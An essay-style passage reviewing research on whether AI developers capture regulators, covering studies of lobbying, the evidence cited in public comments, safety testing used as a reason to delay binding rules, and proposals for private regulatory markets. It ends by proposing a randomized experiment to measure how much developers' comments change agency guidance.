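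Other researchers might also struggle to reproduce the count. Before discussing their differences, the two coders identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44 and on none in the remaining 35.

The experts in 2024 ranked advocacy second among the channels, while Reuters reported lobbying in only 3% of the sampled articles. This is probably because lobbyists work in private, where journalists seldom see them. A study based on news will therefore find plenty of public argument and lawbreaking but miss much of what happens in meetings.

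### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Public comments are easier to study, because federal agencies publish most of them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that companies' comments contain less evidence than most. One might expect them to contain the most if Wagner is right that companies can overwhelm an agency with technical material.

The researchers gathered 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, choosing only those that had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages left 2,664, of which 709 came from businesses. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against a hand-labelled sample.

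Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length, compared with between six and seven for trade associations, between eight and nine for government bodies, and more than nine for universities and civil society groups. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

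The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of the self-citations, and this group included businesses, universities, trade associations and civil society groups. Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38% of universities'.

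Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. I put less weight on this conclusion than they do. They compared comments of equal length, but Wagner worried about volume, and a company that writes three times as much can give officials more to read while citing less per page. Citations are also a poor measure of what a developer knows. If OpenAI described its own unpublished safety tests, officials would learn something nobody else could tell them, but the researchers would have counted no source. The business category also covers every kind of company, so the results are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

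The study reflects poorly on companies that ask for "evidence-based" policy, because they supplied less published evidence than most of the groups they were arguing with.

It doesn't show whether officials changed anything in response, because many of the 40 documents had not led to a regulation. Studies of other fields have compared comments with final rules, and Tran and colleagues summarise their mixed results. The earliest studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, above all businesses, had more influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them,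 perhaps so that the rule would survive a lawsuit.

When a policy overlaps with a company's request, as the 2025 AI Action Plan does with Anthropic's submission, the overlap is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish regulatory capture.

### Is "AI safety" a way to avoid rules or to obtain them?

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that developers use safety techniques to keep regulators away. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, for example by training on computer-generated data so that privacy rules may not apply, or to shape future law. Yew and Judge place safety testing in the second category.

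Their argument about testing goes like this:

1. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
2. They present the tests as rigorous science, so officials can trust these voluntary promises.
3. They also describe the science as immature, so it is too early for detailed laws.
4. Companies and governments pay for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more rigorous and postpones binding rules again.

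The best evidence for the third step is in the companies' letters. In 2024 Amodei told California lawmakers that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI told the Commerce Department that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that the government should help them mature. Anthropic reassured customers that year that its safety policy "will not alter current uses of Claude", which suggests the policy constrained the company little at the time.

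AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar pattern in 2024, when the government signed voluntary testing agreements with developers and much of the industry fought SB 1047. This is a version of the argument that the industry uses its influence to keep rules weak, in this case through safety research.

Yew and Judge show, using examples they selected to illustrate the point, that safety testing can serve a company's interest in delay. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that developers are insincere. The same examples fit an honest view that legislators should not write immature tests into law because the tests would soon be out of date. One way to distinguish this view from a delaying tactic is to see whether a company accepts binding rules as the science improves. By late 2026 Anthropic was asking for compulsory audits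 and for a government power to block models, which is hard to explain as a permanent strategy of delay. OpenAI had also proposed compulsory testing, but without a power to block models.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in AI & Society, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulations to "unjustly enrich themselves". According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, this is because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few large companies hold most of the power. Captured safety rules could entrench those companies and shut out smaller developers, and Metcalf finds the existing proposals for preventing this inadequate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related argument using Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which moral campaigners and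 businesses that stand to profit support the same regulation. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, the moral campaigners.

Metcalf's argument gives lawmakers a good reason to check which developers can afford to comply with a safety rule. However, the argument is about a risk, and the state laws passed since 2025 mostly exempt smaller developers. The two critiques could both be right about different rules or companies.

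### The case for a private role in regulation

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, is perhaps the best published defence of private involvement in AI regulation. They argued that public regulators move much more slowly than AI develops, have too little money to invest in new methods, and are confined to national borders, unlike AI companies. They pointed out that self-driving cars still had no effective system of regulation, even after a crash in 2018 led Uber to suspend its programme.

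*Regulatory Markets* (2026) is a later version of a proposal under which governments would decide what outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The original proposal did not endorse self-regulation by developers, which was mostly what was already happening. The 2026 version notes that several generations of language models had appeared since the first version.

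Their premise about money has held up well, as CAISI's small budget shows. But developers would choose and pay their own regulators. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators with the credit-rating agencies that had an incentive to please the banks paying them before the 2008 financial crisis. Government licensing of the private regulators could counter this, but officials would need enough expertise to notice when a regulator was too lenient, and lack of expertise is one of the problems the proposal is meant to solve.

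A simpler defence of industry participation is that officials can't write good rules about a technology they don't understand. Even Wei and colleagues, who studied the dangers of industry influence, call some participation inevitable and desirable. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

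Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, said that even challengers to the biggest companies were asking the government to intervene. If safety rules mainly protected incumbents, challengers would probably resist them.

These are good arguments for developers giving evidence, especially when the evidence is public and others can respond to it. They are much weaker as a defense of what happened in August 2026, when three leading developers commented on a White House testing framework that their smaller rivals could not read.

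### Why none of these studies can show that influence changed policy

Suppose that *Y*₁ is the policy officials adopted after a company tried to influence them, and *Y*₀ is the policy they would have adopted otherwise. The effect of the influence is

*Y*₁ − *Y*₀

but nobody can observe *Y*₀ directly. Researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, such as similar decisions that the company left alone. None of these studies makes one, so each result is compatible with influence that achieved nothing.

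| Study | What the researchers observed | How this could happen with no effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Experts' views of how companies seek influence | Companies try, and officials ignore them |
| Birhane and colleagues | Tactics and arguments in the news | Journalists report failed attempts as well as successful ones |
| Tran and colleagues | Sources cited in comments | Officials read the comments and keep their draft |
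| Yew and Judge | Ways that safety techniques can serve companies | Officials prefer voluntary standards for their own reasons |

Leach's study of Senate hearings and the general form of the barrier thesis have the same gap. A Pew poll cited by the R Street Institute found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. A legislator who voted for a safety rule may simply have been responding to voters.

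Even a perfect estimate of the effect would not prove capture, because capture also requires that the public lose out. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI policy should confront "capitalist interests" and pursue redistribution and democratic control of technology. By that standard, a voluntary agreement with Anthropic is a defeat for the public, though a free-market critic would be more likely to object to a compulsory agreement.

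### An experiment that could measure influence

An agency could find out how much developers' comments change its own rules. CAISI, for example, publishes draft guidance on testing and invites comments. Suppose it picked 80 separate questions from several drafts, such as how often a developer should retest a model, and did the following:

1. For 40 questions chosen at random, staff revise the draft after reading all the comments.
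2. For the other 40, staff revise it after reading every comment except those from developers and their trade associations.
3. Outside reviewers, who do not know which is which, record whether each revision made the guidance weaker and whether it served the stated purpose better or worse.
4. Staff then read the comments they had missed and finish the guidance, so that nobody's views go unheard.

If, to invent some results, staff weakened 16 of the first 40 answers and 8 of the second 40, the estimated effect would be

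16/40 − 8/40 = 20 percentage points

with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40) = 0.10

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 40 points, so 80 questions would barely be enough to detect even a large effect. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

The reviewers' second judgment, whether developers' comments made the guidance better or worse, would separate capture from useful advice. Changes that weakened the guidance and made it worse would have harmed the public, but changes that weakened and improved it probably removed a pointless requirement. Reviewers would have to agree on the document's purpose beforehand, which is easier for a technical guide than for a law.

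This experiment would cover only written comments, and staff may already know what the developers think. To study meetings, researchers could adapt Kalla and Broockman's experiment on donors and access. They could randomly choose which state legislators receive a briefing from a developer's engineers, then compare the amendments that briefed and unbriefed legislators propose. The developers would have to promise not to lobby the unbriefed legislators, and they have little reason to agree.

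Researchers cannot randomise phone calls to the president, so the closest substitute for an experiment is to compare dated drafts of a policy and see whether the clauses companies objected to changed more than the rest. The 2026 order on pre-release testing allows a small comparison. Officials shortened the government's early access, as industry wanted, but kept the Treasury's role, to which an industry source had also objected. Two clauses are far too few to estimate industry's influence. Historians may eventually have more evidence, because the public can begin requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, although he can keep some categories closed for up to twelve years.
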